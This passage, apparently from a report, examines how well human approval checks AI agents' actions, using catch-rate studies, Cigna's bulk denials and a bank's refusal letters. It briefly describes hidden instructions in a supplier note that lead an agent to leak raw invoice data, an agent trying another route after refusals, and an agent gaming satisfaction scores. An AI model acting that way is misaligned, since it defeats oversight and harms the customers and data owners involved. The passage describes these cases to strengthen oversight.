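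The objectors have a point, because a model that drafts a cleaning schedule and one that summarises deviations pose different risks. But the draft already makes that distinction by allowing language models in non-critical work, where qualified staff must take responsibility for the output. A ban also avoids relying on a reviewer to notice what a fluent summary leaves out.

IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a software vendor's guide updated on 19 October, still describes the annex as a draft. Until the EU adopts a final version, manufacturers have to follow the general rules on computerised systems in Annex 11. US regulators are already acting without AI-specific rules. Scilife, another vendor, reports that an FDA warning letter in April 2026 included a separate heading for "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

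### Choosing between the three lines

Each of these approaches fits a different kind of decision.

| What the rule depends on | Example | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction of the decision | Software may approve care, but a clinician must decide to refuse it | One answer does far more harm than the other if it is wrong | Either answer could do serious harm |
| Whether a person can review the output | Software that explains its advice to a doctor can fall outside the device rules | The reviewer can compare the output with independent facts | The reviewer could check the output but doesn't |
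| A named person's signature | A Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine | One controlled process produces many similar items | The records leave out the fault |

For fee disputes, the bank could copy the insurance rule by letting its agent grant small refunds and requiring an employee to approve refusals. This is close to the result of the break-even test for a new agent. The bank shouldn't copy the rule for transfers to new recipients, because a customer may lose their savings if the agent approves a payment to a fraudster, or lose a house purchase if it blocks a genuine payment.

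How easily a person can check an output is a better guide to whether approval can work than to whether it should be required. An appointment reminder, for example, is easy to check, but there is little reason to do so. If an error would be serious and nobody can check the output, adding an approver achieves little, and the organisation needs to test the system better, redesign it or not use it.

A named employee's signature suits actions that an organisation repeats in bulk. The employee could certify a new fee schedule before the agent uses it, much as a Qualified Person certifies a drug batch. Certifying a day's 500 refusal letters after reading a few would be riskier, because each letter concerns a different account and one sound letter is weak evidence that the next is sound.

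California's statute combines elements of all three approaches, so a patient's doctor can call the clinician who refused the care and ask them to explain the decision.

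## Making human approval a real check

The bank has so far assumed in its calculations that employees who read the agent's letters catch 70 per cent of the wrong ones. The experiment closest to that task, in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients, suggests a rate nearer 30 per cent. The rate depends heavily on how an organisation designs the approval step, so the bank has to measure its own.

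### Why reviewers approve errors

Automation bias is partly a reasonable response to experience. A commentary on Mondaq points out that when a system is right 99.7 per cent of the time, doubting any one output can seem irrational. Its reviewer would read more than 300 correct outputs for each wrong one. The commentary recommends changing the process, for example by adding random checks that reviewers can't anticipate, rather than sending memos that tell staff to review carefully.

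Frequent approval requests wear reviewers down, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* models, and some users respond by turning the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

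People also defer more to AI when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It adds that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong one. An employee who notices an error may still approve the output if refusing requires a manager's permission or puts them behind on a target.

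### Experiments on people who review AI output

Biro and colleagues published the study of patient messages in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, twenty primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before "sending" it.

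The doctors sent 35 to 45 per cent of the wrong drafts unchanged, according to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, so the catch rate was about 25 to 35 per cent. Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. The study was small and simulated, but the doctors were experts doing a familiar task.

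A much larger test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), produced a lower figure. Paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Part of that decline may reflect which testers got that far, since people who click quickly get through more prompts.

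Anthropic published these results to support a new default setting, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of that comparison, and the testers had no projects of their own to protect. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, which still matters for any organisation that combines software with human approval.

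Better information can help reviewers catch more bad requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt caught 45 per cent of the bad requests. Those who also saw the user's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of the combined effect caught 76 per cent, and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

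Most of that gain came from the extra facts. Reviewers who saw the same facts in a plain chronological log had a catch rate of 67.5 per cent, and the study was too small to establish that the better layout made a difference. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and half the requests in the study were bad, a proportion real reviewers seldom face.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice that one group received. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic accuracy of 73.3 per cent in that group, against 84.9 per cent in the group whose advice had no planted errors. These figures measure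 the quality of the diagnoses, not how often the doctors caught the errors.

Earlier work found similar effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which a risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate and sometimes widened racial disparities.

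*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the other nine used online workers with nothing at stake.

Review can also work very well. *For the record*, a review article on software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. A clinician who reviews such a note has usually heard the conversation it describes. But the bank's employee has to look up the facts, and so is in a position closer to that of Biro's doctors.

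### Permission prompts and Cigna's bulk denials

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. They may read a plan more closely than a single command, though they can also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users have at some point skipped permission prompts altogether or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands.

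The best-known case of bulk approval in health insurance predates AI agents. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on PxDx, a system at the US insurer Cigna. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and treatments and flagged any mismatch. Former employees said Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

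That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each case would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal. One patient who did, himself a doctor, was contesting a $350 blood test. He won only when an independent reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test.

Cigna called ProPublica's description incorrect and said that no one was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

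Cigna also tracked how many cases its doctors handled. An article on the website of PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a monthly dashboard where more than 70 Cigna doctors could compare their case totals. Three former medical directors took it as a sign that Cigna valued speed. Cigna told the reporters that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp recommendations and expects thorough, independent reviews.

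The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found a similar problem among British employers. Some managers reviewed the whole application when a candidate had a good automated score, but rejected low-scoring candidates with a click. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked.

### What a low catch rate does to the bank's calculation

At a catch rate of 70 per cent, approving refusal letters broke even at an exposure of $214 per wrong letter. At 30 per cent, the same formula gives:

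$6 ÷ (0.04 × 0.3) = $500

The bank estimated the exposure at $360. At that figure, reviewing 500 letters a day saves an expected $2,160 but costs $3,000. Employees would have to catch about 42 per cent of the wrong letters for the review to break even.

This assumes that the bank still pays for ten minutes of work on each letter. If employees catch 30 per cent of errors by skimming for one minute, and spend the other nine on useful work, a review costs 60 cents and breaks even at $50. A weak check can therefore be worthwhile if it is cheap. But it would let through seven errors in ten, so it is a poor safeguard for an action where a single error would be intolerable.

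### Designing the approval step

The bank can catch more errors by changing what the employee sees. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent told to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The approval prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, so the reviewer has no reason to refuse. Their interface adds the user's original instruction, a statement of what the file contains, and links to the evidence.

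For a refusal letter, the screen should show the customer's complaint, the relevant account entries, the fee schedule in force on that date and the exact letter the bank will send. The facts should come directly from the bank's records, because if the agent has misread a fee, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. The screen could also hide the agent's reasoning until the employee has reached a view. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results, though nobody has shown that the same is true of bank employees.

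**Expertise.** The reviewer needs to know the fee schedule and its exceptions. To meet California's definition of human involvement, the reviewer must also be able to change the decision. Qualified people can still disagree. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement on which were risky scored 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The bank should therefore write down which errors require a refusal, with examples. The ICO's *Human review* checklist for organisations suggests standard procedures for the same purpose.

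An employee who spends ten minutes on each letter can check at most 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the bank assigns five people to check 500 letters in one shift, they have less than five minutes for each. When there are too many letters to check properly, the bank should let some wait or require approval for fewer types, because reviewers would miss more errors if they worked faster.

In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs containing nine figures but could look up only a set number of them. It caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but a person who checks only one of the nine figures also leaves the other eight unverified.

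**The right to refuse.** Employees should be able to refuse a letter without a manager's permission, and their targets should not reward approvals. The agent must also be unable to get around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one person refused several requests, and the agent then tried another route. If the bank's agent could resubmit a refused letter to a second employee, and each employee independently caught 30 per cent of errors, both would refuse a wrong letter only 9 per cent of the time. A refused letter should instead go to someone on the disputes team, who takes over the case.

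**Timeouts.** If no reviewer responds, the letter stays unsent, and the bank can miss the deadline for investigating a disputed debit payment. The software should alert a second reviewer well before then. Claude Code's automatic mode also defaults to inaction when no user is present, ending the run after its actions are repeatedly blocked.

For each letter, the bank should store the version the employee saw, the evidence on the screen, the employee's name, when they opened the letter and when they decided, the decision, and the reason for any refusal. The ICO expects a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI. The bank should log approvals as well, because otherwise it can't calculate a refusal rate or notice approvals that took two seconds.

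### Measuring the catch rate

A low refusal rate alone proves nothing, because it depends on both the agent and the reviewer:

refusal rate = error rate × catch rate + share of letters refused by mistake

A log of refusals does not show what share of an agent's errors employees catch. If employees refuse 1.2 per cent of letters and never refuse a correct one, the agent may be wrong 4 per cent of the time, with employees catching 30 per cent of its errors, or it may be wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, with employees catching them all. In 2019 the UK regulator advised flagging reviewers who both routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs (quoted in Data Protection Report, 2019).

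Time per decision helps identify approvals made without a real check. If opening the account takes 40 seconds, an employee who approves a letter after five seconds has not looked at the account. The bank should look at individual times as well as the average, which can hide a batch of instant approvals. A long time proves less, since the employee may have left the letter open during lunch.

The bank can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It takes old letters, changes a date, a fee or a reason, and mixes them into the queue. Software removes each test letter after the decision so that no customer receives it. Employees should know that tests happen, but not when. Some errors should be omissions, such as a missing sentence about the right to appeal, because *For the record* warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot. The ICO also suggests mystery-shopping exercises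 that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

A handful of planted errors is too few to show whether the check is strong enough. If employees catch 6 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 12 and 54 per cent, so the bank can't tell whether it exceeds the 42 per cent it needs. If they catch 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 per cent, and the bank can conclude that the check is too weak. Planting 100 errors at five a day would take 20 working days and add only 1 per cent to the queue. If planted errors made up a much larger share of the queue, employees might become unusually alert.

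The bank should also count the correct letters that employees refuse. Volunteers using the best interface in Hossain and colleagues' study refused about 14 per cent of legitimate requests. If the bank's employees performed the same way on 500 letters, they would stop about 15 of the 20 wrong ones but also about 68 of the 480 correct ones. They would probably refuse a smaller share of correct letters than this, because the volunteers faced an unusually large number of bad requests.

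### When to revise the rule

A new model, a new permission, a changed law or a near miss should each trigger a review of the approval rule. Test results for one model are weak evidence of how its replacement will perform, so the bank may need to return to approving each letter until it has tested the new one. If the agent gains the power to close accounts, the bank needs a separate rule for closures, however good the agent's record with letters. Pan warns in The Business Times that people still change the policies governing agents much more slowly than the agents act. One simple remedy is to have the bank's software withhold any new permission until someone has recorded an approval rule for it.

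A change in the law can add an action to the veto list, as California's statute on dismissals will in July 2027. It can also change the exposure, for example by raising a penalty.

A near miss is a serious error that someone stopped in time. If employees catch 30 per cent of such errors, about 2.3 get through for each one they stop, so a near miss does not prove that the check works. After a near miss, the bank should search the letters it has already sent for the same fault.

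Some changes have no obvious trigger. The commentary on Mondaq describes agents that gradually drift from their purpose while each action still looks normal, such as a customer service agent that raises its satisfaction scores by avoiding difficult conversations. The bank could track the share of disputes its agent refuses each month, by type of fee, and investigate any unexplained change.

### How much evidence justifies dropping an approval

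On the bank's earlier figures, human approval of refusal letters cost more than it saved when only 1 per cent of the letters were wrong. Before dropping approval, the bank needs evidence that the error rate is that low. It could recheck a random sample of *n* letters. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 299.

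As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free cases needed is about three divided by the error rate that the bank wants to rule out. The calculation assumes that the recheck finds every error. If reviewers notice only 30 per cent, the bank needs more than three times as many cases:

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases, if the recheck finds every error | Error-free cases, if it finds 30 per cent |
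|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 74 | 249 |
| 1 per cent | 299 | 998 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | 9,985 |

An ordinary run of approvals is therefore much weaker evidence than a careful recheck by a second person. At 25 letters a day, the bank could recheck 299 letters in 12 working days. If it found one error, it would have to recheck 473 letters in total to support the same claim.

The sample also has to resemble the letters the agent will send. If a fifth of the letters concern late fees, a sample of 299 contains only about 60 late-fee letters, which is enough to rule out an error rate of about 5 per cent for that group but not 1 per cent. The bank could keep approval for late fees and drop it for the rest. It should continue to review a sample and decide in advance what result would bring approval back.

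For some actions, no realistic amount of evidence would justify dropping human approval. Ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 error-free cases, and an organisation can't drop an approval that the law requires, however good the agent's record is. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even when they use its automatic mode.

### Whether models recognise when to ask

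An organisation could also let the model decide when it needs a person. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests this ability on 2,400 cases based on real incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management. In each case, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and the model must comply, refuse or pass the decision to a higher authority. Each of these three responses is correct in a third of the cases.

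Eight models, most of them small and all older than today's best, chose correctly 59 per cent of the time on average. When they complied, they were right in 41 to 92 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The two lowest-scoring models never escalated a case unnecessarily, but they were wrong in most of the cases where they complied. Few requests for help are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, just as a low refusal rate is weak evidence that a reviewer is careful.

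Splitting the judgement among several AI agents did not help. Sheshanarayana and Magar had separate agents check policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight, and another make the final decision. Average accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The share of cases that the system escalated when it should have complied or refused rose from 3.8 to 28.3 per cent, which at a bank would mean many more letters for employees to read. The models also became less consistent when the researchers reworded a request to add urgency, authority or social pressure.

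Newer models may do better, and institutions draw the line between refusing and escalating differently. But the results are a good reason not to let the agent decide which actions are exempt from approval. The bank's agent can request help with a letter that the rule would let it send, while separate software holds back every letter that requires approval, whether or not the agent requests help.
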